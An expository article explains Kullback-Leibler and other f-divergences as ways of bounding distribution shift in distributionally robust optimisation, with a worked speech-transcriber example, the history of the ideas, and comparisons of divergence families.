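# Kullback-Leibler and f-divergences as measures of distribution shift in robustness analysis

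## Why a distance between data distributions is needed

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is one of the f-divergences, a family of measures that give different weight to large and small differences. Statisticians devised these measures in the middle of the twentieth century, mostly to tell populations apart. Robustness analysis, the study of how badly a system can perform when conditions change, uses them to specify which changes in the data to guard against. An engineer tests a model on data from one distribution, states how far the data may drift once the model is in use, and calculates the worst average performance across all distributions within that distance.

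Suppose a speech transcription system gets 2.7% of the words wrong on a large collection of test recordings. As its makers add more recordings of the same kind, the measured error rate will converge to the true rate for that kind. But the rate may differ for other kinds of recordings, and the mix in use rarely matches the mix in the test. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point to speech recognisers that do worse for people with minority accents, and to models that lose accuracy on new test data even when the people who collected the data followed the original procedure.

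### Shift as reweighting

P denotes the reference distribution, from which the test data come, and Q denotes a shifted distribution that may arise when the model is used. An outcome is one complete case, here a recording with its correct transcript. The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives probability. The loss is a number that scores the model on a single outcome, such as the share of words it gets wrong. Because the outcome is random, the loss is a random variable, and its average is the expected loss. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the expected loss is the failure rate, so every bound on expected loss also applies to failure rates.

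After training, the loss on each outcome is fixed, and only the probability of each outcome changes between P and Q. The likelihood ratio L = dQ/dP measures how many times as probable an outcome is under Q as under P. With a finite list of outcomes, L is the outcome's probability under Q divided by its probability under P. The table shows this calculation for three kinds of recording.

| Kind of recording | P | Loss | Q | L | P × L × loss |
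|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear speech | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.0072 |
| Background noise | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 2 | 0.0160 |
| Unfamiliar accent | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 6 | 0.0600 |
| Expected loss under Q | | | | | 0.0832 |

Under P the expected loss is 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.027. Under Q it is 0.0832, about three times as high, although the model has not changed at all. The last column works because P × L is Q. Writing ℓ for the loss and E for an average under the distribution in the subscript:

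E_Q[ℓ] = E_P[L · ℓ]

The loss under Q is an average over the test distribution P, with each outcome weighted by L. These weights average 1 under P because Q's probabilities must sum to 1, so if some outcomes gain probability, others must lose it.

The table simplifies by grouping many recordings into each row, and its arithmetic is right only if the mix within each row is the same in use as in the test. If the accents in use are stronger than those in the test, 0.50 is too low. Treating each recording as a separate outcome removes the problem in principle, but L then consists of a weight for every recording, and nobody can list those weights in advance.

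If recordings from the new setting are already available, even without transcripts, an engineer can sometimes estimate L by reweighting the old data to resemble them, which is one form of domain adaptation. But Duchi and Namkoong object that the target is usually unknown before deployment, so there are no recordings to collect. They instead treat L as unknown and consider the worst it could be.

### What a limit on the distance buys

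Suppose first that Q can be any distribution on the support of P. The worst choice puts all the probability on unfamiliar accents, with L equal to 50 there and 0 elsewhere, and gives an expected loss of 0.50. No Q on that support does worse, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. The bound is therefore just the largest loss in the table and does not depend on the frequencies 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. This makes it useless for failure rates, because a model that fails on one test case in a million gets the same bound of 100% as a model that fails on half of them. If Q can also leave the support, for example by including a language that P never produces, even the 0.50 bound no longer holds, and the only bound left is the maximum possible loss.

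The frequencies matter again once Q's distance from P is limited. Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities P and Q give to any one event, is the easiest distance to work with by hand. If it is at most 0.10 and there are still only three kinds of recording, Q can differ from P by a shift of up to 0.10 in probability from one kind to another. The most harmful shift is from clear speech, where the loss is 0.01, to unfamiliar accents, where it is 0.50. This adds 0.10 × 0.49 = 0.049 to the expected loss, so the worst case is 0.076. The worst case equals the test result of 0.027 when the limit is 0, and returns to 0.50 when the limit is 0.98, because Q can then consist entirely of unfamiliar accents.

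The analysis allows every distribution Q whose divergence from P is at most a radius ρ. These distributions form the divergence ball, also called an ambiguity set or uncertainty set. The worst-case expected loss is the highest expected loss under any distribution in the ball.

Each f-divergence has a generator f, a convex function with f(1) = 0, and the divergence is the average of f(L) under P. Where L is 1 everywhere, nothing has shifted and the divergence is 0. Total variation, for instance, has the generator |t − 1|/2. Duchi and Namkoong use the likelihood ratio to restate the worst-case problem without mentioning Q:

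maximise E_P[L · ℓ] over all L ≥ 0, subject to E_P[L] = 1 and E_P[f(L)] ≤ ρ

The search over distributions is now a search over weights on the test data. The first constraint makes the weights a legitimate distribution, and the second limits how uneven they can be. The choice of f determines how much uneven weights add to the divergence, and therefore whether the limit ρ allows a weight of 50 on one rare outcome.

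*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2019) places the method between two older ones. If the set of candidate distributions contains only the true one, the problem is ordinary stochastic optimisation, in which the decision maker knows the probabilities and minimises an average. If it contains every distribution on the support, the problem is classical robust optimisation, in which the decision maker ignores probabilities and prepares for the worst single outcome. A ball of distributions with a moderate radius falls between the two, and its usefulness depends on the radius.

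The guarantee holds only if the data met in use lie in the ball, and this cannot be calculated from P. The worst case is also an upper limit, not a forecast. The Q in the table is at a total variation of 0.18 from P and produces 0.083, well below the worst case of 0.115 at that radius. The worst case is higher because its Q puts the whole shift where the model is weakest, while the Q in the table puts part of its shift into background noise. Duchi and Namkoong accept that the method is more conservative than most domain adaptation, partly because the ball lets inputs and correct answers change together, whereas domain adaptation usually assumes that only the inputs change.

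### Sampling error and real change

Researchers draw the same ball for two quite different reasons, sampling error and real change, and the formulas look nearly identical on the page.

Sampling error comes from the fact that nobody has P itself. The testers have a finite sample. Suppose they collected 1,000 recordings and 20 of them had unfamiliar accents. The observed share is 2%, but the usual 95% interval for the true share runs from about 1.1% to 2.9%. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*, build a divergence ball around the observed frequencies as a confidence set: they choose the radius so that the ball contains the true distribution with a stated probability, such as 95%, at least approximately. The radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the size of the sample. With 100,000 recordings the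 interval for accents narrows to between 1.9% and 2.1%. (The interval narrows tenfold while the radius falls a hundredfold, because for small differences a divergence with a smooth generator grows with the square of the difference.)

More test recordings from the old region do not help when the data itself changes. Suppose the company launches the transcriber in a new region and 12% of the recordings now have accents unfamiliar to the system. Even if the testers had known P perfectly, the launch would still have moved the data to Q. Duchi and Namkoong therefore hold ρ fixed as the sample grows. They state that the choice depends on the modeller's goal, with a radius of ρ/n for good performance on the distribution that generated the data and a constant ρ for robustness to a shift.

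For three kinds of recording and a sample of 100,000, the 95% confidence ball of Ben-Tal and colleagues has a Kullback-Leibler radius of about 0.00003 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The Q in the table lies 0.165 nats from P, more than five thousand times as far, so a result that is "robust with 95% confidence" is not guaranteed to hold in the new region.

The two reasons also differ in how the radius can be justified. Ben-Tal and colleagues want an uncertainty set to agree with the available data, be statistically meaningful, and leave a problem that a computer can solve in reasonable time. Their confidence sets are statistically meaningful because the radius comes from sampling theory. Sampling theory cannot be used to predict how far a new region will differ from the old one, so for real change the radius has to come from past shifts, knowledge of the setting, or judgement.

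An analysis may need to account for both sampling error and real change in the distribution. Duchi and Namkoong centre their ball of distributions on the observed sample, since that is all they have, and keep the radius fixed to cover real change. Sampling error then causes error in their estimate of the worst case, and they bound this error separately.

### Where the idea came from

Kullback-Leibler and f-divergences were developed before they were used to measure distribution shift. Csiszár, in *Stochastics*, a history of Hungarian work on information theory, credits Abraham Wald with the first essential use of the Kullback-Leibler quantity, in his theory of statistical tests that examine data one observation at a time. Wald did not name it. Kullback and Leibler (1951), in *On information and sufficiency*, extended Claude Shannon's definition of information from communication to probability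 distributions in general. According to *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, their statistical problem was discrimination, which means deciding which of two populations a sample comes from. Ten years later Rényi, in *On Measures of Entropy and Information*, applied the divergence to Markov chains, processes that jump at random between a fixed set of states. He proved that the divergence between a chain's current distribution and its long-run distribution falls to zero, and remarked that a whole class of convex functions would have worked as well as the logarithm. Csiszár followed up that remark in 1963 by defining a divergence for every convex function f. Morimoto in the same year, and Ali and Silvey in 1966, independently defined the same family.

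The idea of optimising for the worst case arose separately from divergences. Rahimian and Mehrotra trace it to Herbert Scarf, who worked out how many papers a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Control engineers combined worst-case optimisation with a divergence around 2000. Petersen (2006), in *Minimax LQG Control*, describes a controller that minimises the worst expected cost over every noise distribution within a limit on relative entropy, another name for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. He and his co-authors had introduced that limit in papers of 1999 and 2000. In economics, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2006), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, applied the same limit to a decision maker who fears that the trusted model is only approximately right. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, confirm that this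 fear motivated their first version in 2001. In operations research, some earlier work had used single divergences. For example, Calafiore applied Kullback-Leibler to investment portfolios, and Klabjan and co-authors applied chi-squared to inventories. Ben-Tal and colleagues then treated the f-divergences as a family in a 2013 paper in *Management Science*. By then the field was called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), a name Rahimian and Mehrotra credit to Delage and Ye. In machine learning, DRO means choosing a model's parameters to minimise the worst-case expected loss. It appeals there largely because training data contain groups that nobody has labelled, such as speakers with a rare accent, and a model can perform badly on such a group while its average loss looks fine.

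## Kullback-Leibler divergence

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from P is the average of log L, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, over outcomes that come from Q. For a finite list of outcomes with probabilities q and p:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ q · log(q/p) = E_Q[log L]

For a continuous quantity such as the length of a recording, q and p are densities and an integral replaces the sum. Changing the units from seconds to minutes multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio L and the divergence stay the same. An average under Q is an average under P with weights L, so the divergence also equals E_P[L log L], which is the f-divergence with generator t log t.

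For a fair coin, P = (0.5, 0.5), and a biased one, Q = (0.9, 0.1), with heads listed first, L is 1.8 for heads and 0.2 for tails.

KL(Q‖P) = 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

KL(P‖Q) = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats

KL(Q‖P) is never negative, even though individual terms in it can be. The function t log t is strictly convex and its tangent at t = 1 is t − 1, so t log t ≥ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Substituting L for t and averaging under P gives KL(Q‖P) ≥ E_P[L] − 1 = 0, with equality only if L is 1 everywhere, which means that Q and P are the same. Some works, including *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021), write the generator as t log t − t + 1, which gives the same divergence because the extra terms average to zero.

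### What a nat measures

In data compression, KL(Q‖P) is the average extra length per outcome when a code designed for P encodes data from Q. The ideal codeword for an outcome of probability p has length log(1/p), so common outcomes get short codewords. On data from Q, the code for P averages Σ q log(1/p), while a code for Q averages Σ q log(1/q). With the two coins, a code for the fair coin uses one bit per toss, and a code for the biased coin, applied to long runs of tosses, needs only 0.469 bits per toss. The difference is 0.531 bits, or 0.368 nats.

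Kullback and Leibler wanted to distinguish two populations, and for that purpose log L is the evidence that one observation gives for Q against P. Likelihood ratios of independent observations multiply, so their logarithms add. Each head adds 0.588 nats of evidence for the biased coin, and each tail subtracts 1.609. If the coin is biased, the evidence grows by an average of 0.368 nats per toss and takes about 19 tosses to reach 6.9 nats, which multiplies the odds by 1,000. If the coin is fair, the evidence falls by an average of 0.511 nats per toss and takes about 14 tosses to reach −6.9 nats. The fair coin takes fewer tosses to identify because it often lands tails, and each tail is strong evidence against a coin that rarely does.

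In the speech example, the KL divergence of the new region from the test distribution is 0.165 nats, so about 42 recordings, sorted by kind, would give odds of 1,000 to 1 that the data had changed. A shift of 0.001 nats would take about 6,900 recordings. Stein's lemma, a standard result on statistical tests, makes this relationship precise. If an alarm must detect Q with some fixed probability, such as 99%, its lowest possible false-alarm rate shrinks roughly as e^(−n·KL(Q‖P)), where n is the number of observations.

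KL also measures how often chance alone makes a sample from P look like Q. Let B be a set of distributions, for instance all coins that show heads at least 90% of the time. Sanov's theorem concerns the probability that n independent draws from P have frequencies that lie in B:

(1/n) · log Pr(frequencies in B) → −(smallest KL(Q‖P) over Q in B)

*The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) states the theorem as a pair of bounds, one for B with its boundary and one for B without it. The limit exists when the bounds are equal, as they are for the coins. It depends only on the member of B nearest to P, because the probability of landing near any other member shrinks faster.

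According to *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics* (2025), Sanov started from the exact probability. The chance that n draws have frequencies q is n!/Π(nq)! × Πp^(nq), where Π multiplies over the outcomes. Stirling's approximation replaces log n! with n log n − n, and the logarithm of the whole expression becomes −n Σ q log(q/p), which is −n·KL(Q‖P). The approximation drops terms that are small compared with n, so the agreement improves as the sample grows. For a fair coin:

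| Tosses n | Probability of at least 90% heads | −(1/n) × log of that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.453 |
| 100 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.387 |
| 1,000 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁶² | 0.371 |
| Limit | | 0.368 |

The proof in *Applications of Information Theory* (2016) also gives a bound for finite samples. Any particular set of frequencies q has probability at most e^(−n·KL(Q‖P)). With three kinds of recording and n = 1,000, there are only 501,501 possible sets of frequencies, so adding up their probabilities shows that the chance of 1,000 recordings from P having frequencies 0.165 nats or more away from P is below about 10⁻⁶⁶.

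A KL ball of radius ρ thus contains the frequencies that n draws from P would show with probability of roughly e^(−nρ) or more, and excludes rarer ones. Sanov's theorem is a result about sampling, so it cannot justify a radius for a real change such as the launch in a new region.

### Adding up the parts of a shift

Most outcomes have several parts. A recording has a kind, a length and a correct transcript. For two parts X and Y, the probability of the pair is the probability of X times the probability of Y given X. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, which gives the chain rule:

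KL for (X, Y) = KL for X + average over Q of the KL for Y given X

In the speech example, let X be the kind of recording and Y the strength of the accent. The change in the mix of kinds contributes 0.165 nats. Suppose half of the unfamiliar accents were strong in the test, and 80% are strong in the new region. The KL divergence between (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5) is 0.193 nats, and unfamiliar accents make up 12% of the recordings under Q, so this change adds 0.12 × 0.193 = 0.023 nats, for a total of 0.188. Grouping outcomes into coarse kinds can lower the KL divergence but never raise it, which is known as the data processing inequality.

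The chain rule also splits the KL divergence between joint distributions of inputs X and correct answers Y into two terms, one for the change in X and one for the change in Y given X. A KL ball bounds only their sum, so the worst case may involve a change in either or both.

When the parts are independent under both P and Q, the average in the second term is the KL for Y, and the divergences add. This additivity explains the factor n in Stein's lemma and makes KL grow with the number of features.

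Suppose a feature has a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, with standard deviation 1, and its mean moves from 0 to μ. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio at a value x is μx − μ²/2. Under Q the average of x is μ, so

KL(Q‖P) = μ² − μ²/2 = μ²/2

A shift of 0.1 standard deviations gives a divergence of 0.005 nats. This is almost undetectable in one observation, and the best guess at whether a value came from P or Q is right 52% of the time. If 1,000 independent features each shift by 0.1 standard deviations, the total divergence is 5 nats. The sum of the features then shifts by 3.16 of its standard deviations, and the best guess from a single example is right 94% of the time.

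For robustness analysis, 5 nats is a very large radius. A distribution made up only of unfamiliar accents, which had probability 0.02 in the test, lies log 50 = 3.9 nats from P, so a ball of radius 5 contains it and the worst-case expected loss returns to 0.50, the largest loss in the table. More generally, a distribution that keeps only the failures lies log(1/failure rate) from P, so at 5 nats the bound on the failure rate is 100% for any model that fails on more than 0.7% of the test data. A ball large enough to contain a slight change in every feature therefore gives a bound that is close to useless. A radius of 0.165 gives an informative bound, but it allows a shift of only 0.018 standard deviations per feature if all 1,000 features move equally.

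KL also counts changes that do not affect the loss. A new microphone with a faint hum alters every instant of a recording, so the KL divergence between the old and new data could be many nats, even if a transcriber makes no more mistakes than before.

Real features are rarely independent, and correlation can matter more than their number. If every pair of the 1,000 features has a correlation of 0.5, raising all of the means by 0.1 gives a divergence of only 0.01 nats, because the features often rise together under P. Raising half of the means by 0.1 and lowering the other half by 0.1 gives a divergence of 10 nats. The number of pixels or audio samples is therefore a poor guide to the size of a shift, which depends on how far the data move in directions in which they vary little under P.

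D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, found the same difficulty in medicine and social science. Researchers who compare treated with untreated people often assume "strict overlap", meaning that everyone's probability of treatment, given their recorded characteristics, is between some η and 1 − η. This assumption limits the likelihood ratio between the two groups. With groups of equal size and η = 0.1, the ratio lies between 1/9 and 9, and the KL divergence is at most 1.76 nats however many characteristics the researchers record. By the chain rule, if they record 1,000 characteristics, each adds less than 0.002 nats on average beyond the ones before it. D'Amour and colleagues therefore argue that the assumption is stronger than investigators probably realise. If the characteristics are Gaussian, any difference in means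 makes the likelihood ratio unbounded in the tails, so strict overlap fails even though the KL divergence is only μ²/2 for a difference of μ standard deviations.

They point out that overlap is easier to satisfy if the groups differ only through a simple summary of the characteristics. The engineer can make a similar assumption in robustness analysis. If P and Q differ only in the mix of kinds, then by the chain rule the KL between whole recordings equals the KL between the mixes, so the engineer can set the radius on three numbers and ignore the waveform. But the engineer cannot confirm from the old test data that only the mix has changed.

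### Which distribution comes first

KL(Q‖P) and KL(P‖Q) can be very far apart, as four possible shifts in the speech example show.

| Shifted distribution Q | KL(Q‖P) | KL(P‖Q) |
|---|---|---|
| The new region: 72% clear, 16% noisy, 12% unfamiliar accents | 0.165 | 0.110 |
| The test mix with all noisy recordings removed | 0.083 | infinite |
| Unfamiliar accents only | 3.91 | infinite |
| 90% the test mix, 10% a language absent from the test | infinite | 0.105 |

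KL(Q‖P) is infinite whenever Q gives probability to an outcome that P never produces, because the ratio q/p then has a zero in the denominator. A limit on KL(Q‖P) therefore rules out new outcomes, however rare, but allows existing ones to disappear, since an outcome with q = 0 contributes nothing to the sum. A limit on KL(P‖Q) instead requires Q to keep some probability on every outcome that P produces, but allows Q to add new ones.

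KL(Q‖P) can also be infinite when P and Q have the same support, if Q has much heavier tails. This happens when P is Gaussian and Q is Cauchy, a bell-shaped distribution whose extreme values are so common that it has no mean. In the tails, log(q/p) then grows so fast that its average under Q is infinite. The reverse divergence, KL(P‖Q), is finite.

Robustness sets normally limit KL(Q‖P), with the shifted distribution Q as the first argument. *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications* (2020) centres such a set on frequencies from historical data, and *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* uses the same argument order for a set centred on a fitted density. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust planning methods, describes KL as the most prevalent f-divergence in both robust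 planning and distributionally robust optimisation.

The main reason for this order is that it keeps Q within the support of P, so the engineer can calculate the worst case by reweighting the test data. A ball that limited KL(P‖Q) to 0.105 would contain the last row of the table, which includes a language absent from the test data, so the engineer could not use that data to measure how the transcriber performs on it. The usual order also makes the calculation easy because the worst-case weights are an exponential function of the loss (exponential tilting).

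A Kullback-Leibler ball of any finite radius excludes every distribution that contains a new language, even if that language makes up only one recording in a million. An engineer who expects new kinds of input needs to use a different distance or account for those inputs separately.

For a confidence set around observed frequencies P, there is a good argument for using KL(P‖Q) rather than KL(Q‖P). If Q is the true distribution, Sanov's theorem puts the probability of observing P at about e^(−n·KL(P‖Q)), so the plausible candidates for Q are those with a small KL(P‖Q). The choice seldom matters for large samples, because the plausible candidates are then close to P and the two orders nearly agree. Between a fair coin and one with 51% heads, both divergences are about 0.0002 nats.

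### Shifts that follow one another

A metric must be the same in both directions and satisfy the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C can never exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. KL fails both conditions. In the Gaussian case, it violates the triangle inequality because μ²/2 grows as the square of the shift in the mean. A shift of one standard deviation gives 0.5 nats, so two such shifts in the same direction add up to 1 nat, but a single shift of two standard deviations gives 2 nats.

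This matters when data drift slowly. Suppose a feature's mean rises by 0.1 standard deviations every month, and a team compares each month's data with the previous month's. It measures 0.005 nats every time. After ten months the measurements add up to 0.05, but the data lie 0.5 nats from where they began. A guarantee for a ball of radius 0.05 around the original test data would have lapsed in the fourth month, when the true divergence reached 0.08. (If each month's change affected a different, independent feature, the divergences would simply add.)

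For Gaussian distributions there is a limit to how bad this can get. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, calculated the largest divergence that two steps of ε₁ and ε₂ nats can produce together, in any number of dimensions. For small steps it is approximately

ε₁ + ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂) = (√ε₁ + √ε₂)²

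For small steps, the square roots of the divergences add, as they do when the mean keeps moving in one direction. Two steps of 0.005 nats can therefore reach about 0.02. *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (2021) gave an earlier, looser bound of 0.04. For larger steps, changing the variance can produce a larger total divergence than changing the mean. Xiao and colleagues' exact formula gives a maximum of 3.3 nats for two steps of 0.5 nats, reached when each step multiplies the variance of one feature by about 3.15. They suggest using the result in reinforcement learning, where it could extend a safety guarantee for one update of a system's behaviour to several updates in a row.

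Without the Gaussian assumption, ε₁ and ε₂ alone do not bound the total divergence. Suppose an outcome has probability 10⁻²⁰ under P, rises to 0.001, and later rises to 0.1. The divergence is 0.04 nats for the first step, because so little probability moves, and 0.37 nats for the second. But the divergence from P to the final distribution is 4.3 nats, more than ten times the sum. A team that relies on a KL guarantee over a long period therefore has to compare new data with the original reference distribution, even if little has changed since the last check.

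## The f-divergence family and how its members compare

A KL ball excludes any distribution in which a new language makes up even one recording in a million, but a fairly small ball can include a distribution with no noisy recordings at all. Both properties come from the generator t log t, and a different generator gives a ball with different properties.

If Q stays within the support of P, the f-divergence with generator f is E_P[f(L)], where f is convex and f(1) = 0. An outcome with probability p under P and q under Q contributes p · f(q/p). With t = q/p this equals q · f(t)/t, so as p shrinks to zero the contribution approaches q times the limit of f(t)/t for large t. That limit extends the definition to outcomes that P never produces:

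D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(L)] + (limit of f(t)/t) · Q(outcomes with p = 0)

An outcome with probability p under P and zero under Q contributes p · f(0), where f(0) is the limit of f(t) as t falls to zero. Either limit can be infinite.

### Why the generator must be convex

By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. L has mean 1 under P, so E_P[f(L)] ≥ f(1) = 0, and every f-divergence is nonnegative. If f is strictly convex at 1, the divergence is zero only when Q and P are the same.

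A non-negative function that is not convex fails in a different way. For example, √|t − 1| is zero at t = 1 and positive everywhere else. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely under P and have likelihood ratios of 1 and 3. The function's average over them is (0 + 1.41)/2 = 0.71. Merging them into one outcome gives a ratio of 2, where the function equals 1. Discarding information has made P and Q look more different, which cannot happen with a convex generator.

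Convexity also makes the worst case easier to compute. The likelihood ratio of a mixture of two distributions is the same mixture of their ratios, so by convexity any mixture of two distributions in the ball is also in the ball. Because the expected loss is linear in Q, every local maximum over the ball is also a global maximum.

The generator is not unique. Adding c(t − 1) to f does not change the divergence, since L − 1 averages zero, and Sason (2018) notes in *On f-Divergences* that two generators define the same divergence only if they differ in this way. Multiplying f by a constant rescales the divergence, and papers choose different constants. Sason and Verdú (2015) use |t − 1| for total variation in *f-Divergence Inequalities*, so their version runs from 0 to 2. Harremoës and Vajda (2010) define chi-squared with a factor of one half in *On Pairs of f-divergences and their Joint Range*.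 Love and Bayraksan report in *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs* that some papers on robust optimisation use "Kullback-Leibler" for the reverse order. Because of these differences, it is worth checking a paper's formula before copying a radius from it.

### The main members

| Divergence | Generator f(t) | Range | Symmetric | Q adds an outcome | Q drops an outcome | Typical use |
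|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | t log t | 0 to ∞ | no | infinite | finite | robust control and planning |
| Reverse KL, KL(P‖Q) | −log t | 0 to ∞ | no | finite | infinite | likelihood-based confidence sets |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | 0 to ∞ | no | infinite | finite | tests of fit, inventory models |
| Total variation | abs(t − 1)/2 | 0 to 1 | yes | finite | finite | limits on the change in any event's probability |
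| Squared Hellinger | (√t − 1)²/2 | 0 to 1 | yes | finite | finite | density estimation |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½[t log t − (1 + t) log((1 + t)/2)] | 0 to log 2 | yes | finite | finite | comparing data sets with different supports |
| Cressie-Read power of order α | (t^α − α(t − 1) − 1)/(α(α − 1)) | 0 to 1/(α(1 − α)) if 0 < α < 1, otherwise 0 to ∞ | only at α = ½ | infinite if α ≥ 1 | infinite if α ≤ 0 | tests of fit |
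| Ratio cap | 0 if t ≤ c, otherwise ∞ | 0 or ∞ | no | infinite | zero, if L stays within c | financial risk |

An f-divergence is at most f(0) plus the limit of f(t)/t as t goes to infinity, a bound Sason and Verdú credit to Vajda. It reaches this value when the distributions P and Q have no outcome in common.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M), where M is the equal mixture of P and Q. It stays finite because the support of M covers those of both P and Q.

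Swapping P and Q turns the generator f(t) into t · f(1/t), which exchanges f(0) with the limit of f(t)/t as t goes to infinity. Love and Bayraksan point out that a symmetric divergence must therefore either allow outcomes both to appear and to disappear, or allow neither. Jeffreys' divergence, the sum of KL and reverse KL, allows neither.

### Powers and Rényi divergence

Most of the divergences in the table belong, up to a constant factor, to the Cressie-Read power family, which has one parameter, α. The power divergence is half of chi-squared at α = 2, four times squared Hellinger at α = ½, and half of chi-squared with P and Q exchanged at α = −1. The formula is undefined at α = 1 and α = 0, where its limits are KL and reverse KL, respectively.

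Rényi's divergence uses the same average of L^α but puts a logarithm outside it:

R_α(Q‖P) = log E_P[L^α] / (α − 1)

The Rényi divergence of order α is not an f-divergence because it takes the logarithm of E_P[L^α]. But E_P[L^α] equals 1 + α(α − 1) times the power divergence, so for any fixed positive α other than 1, the Rényi and power divergences are increasing functions of each other. Every Rényi ball of order α is therefore a power divergence ball with a different radius. At α = 2, for example, R₂ = log(1 + chi-squared).

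*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) shows that the Rényi divergence R_α never falls as α rises. For the speech transcriber's new region, R_α is 0.067 at order ½, 0.165 at order 1 (which is KL) and 0.480 at order 2. As α goes to infinity, R_α approaches the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio, here log 6 = 1.79. At high orders, R_α depends almost entirely on the outcome whose probability grows by the largest factor.

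The ratio cap is the limit of Rényi balls with radius fixed at log c as the order α goes to infinity. The ball shrinks as α rises, and at infinite order it contains exactly the distributions with L ≤ c. Love and Bayraksan reach the same set through the generator in the table, which is zero up to c and infinite above it. The worst case over this set is the conditional value-at-risk familiar from finance.

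KL and the other Rényi divergences add across independent features. Because log(1 + chi-squared) is the Rényi divergence of order 2, 1 + chi-squared multiplies across them. If 1,000 independent Gaussian features each shift by 0.1 standard deviations, KL is 5 nats and chi-squared is about 22,000. Squared Hellinger is 0.71 and total variation is 0.89, both close to their maximum of 1.

### Processing the data cannot increase a divergence

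The previous section used the data processing inequality for KL. It holds for every f-divergence, and the proof needs only Jensen's inequality.

Suppose an engineer sorts the outcomes into groups. The likelihood ratio of a group is Q(group)/P(group), and this is the average of L within the group under P. Because f is convex, f of that average is at most the average of f(L) within the group. Weighting each group by its probability under P and adding up gives

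Σ P(group) · f(average L in group) ≤ Σ P(group) · (average f(L) in group)

The left side is the divergence after grouping and the right side is the divergence before it.

Some processing is random, such as a transcriber that samples its output. Let X be the recording and Y the output, and suppose the rule for producing Y from X is the same under P and Q. The rule's probabilities then cancel in the likelihood ratio of the pair (X, Y), so the pair has the same divergence as X alone. Discarding X groups together all pairs with the same Y, and grouping cannot raise the divergence. Processing therefore cannot make data from two distributions easier to distinguish, as Luccioli (2025) says in *Information theory in Lean*. The talk describes a project to formalise the theory in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

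For robustness analysis, the important kind of processing is scoring. The model turns a recording into a transcript and the test turns the transcript into a loss, so the distribution of losses diverges by no more than the distribution of recordings. Suppose each loss in the speech example is a probability of failure, so the failure rate is 2.7% under P and 8.3% in the new region. Between those two failure rates KL is 0.039, chi-squared is 0.12 and total variation is 0.056. Between the two mixes of recordings they are 0.165, 0.616 and 0.18. A radius for the data therefore also works as a radius for any score, whichever model produces it. (The inequality limits the divergence between two distributions of scores. An average score can still move a long way if individual scores have no upper limit.)

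Grouping does not change an f-divergence when L is constant within each group. This is the case when only the mix of kinds changes, so the three proportions give the exact value of any f-divergence, as they do for KL.

### Small shifts and matched radii

For a smooth generator, Taylor's formula around t = 1 gives

f(L) ≈ f′(1)(L − 1) + ½ f″(1)(L − 1)²

The first term averages to zero under P. The average of (L − 1)² is chi-squared, so

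D_f(Q‖P) ≈ ½ f″(1) · chi-squared

For small shifts, every smooth member is thus a multiple of chi-squared, and the multiple depends only on the second derivative of f at 1. This derivative is 2 for chi-squared, 1 for KL and ¼ for squared Hellinger. The radii matched to a KL radius of ρ are therefore 2ρ for chi-squared, ρ/4 for squared Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon, and ρ for reverse KL. The Cressie-Read formula is scaled so that every power has a second derivative of 1 and therefore the same radius ρ.

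Neither total variation nor the ratio cap has a matched radius. Total variation lacks one because its generator has a corner at t = 1. If a shift in a Gaussian's mean shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01 standard deviations, KL falls a hundredfold but total variation falls only tenfold.

For the approximation to hold, Sason requires Q to approach P in a strong sense, with L close to 1 for every outcome, including the rare ones. The table shows three shifts in the mix of recordings, with each divergence scaled so that matched radii are equal.

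| Shift | ½ × chi-squared | KL | 4 × squared Hellinger | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the way to the new region | 0.0031 | 0.0027 | 0.0026 | 0.0024 |
| The new region | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.132 | 0.110 |
| All noisy recordings removed | 0.043 | 0.083 | 0.163 | infinite |

All four values agree within 3% a hundredth of the way to the new region. A tenth of the way there, the largest is 26% above the smallest. The unfamiliar accents cause most of this gap, since their ratio is already 1.5. At the new region itself, half of chi-squared is nearly three times reverse KL.

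### What separates the members for large shifts

The divergences rank in opposite orders in the last two rows of the table. Chi-squared is the highest in the new region, where a rare outcome becomes six times as common, and the lowest when the noisy recordings disappear. The second derivative of a Cressie-Read generator is t^(α − 2), so a higher α puts more weight on ratios above 1 and less on ratios below it.

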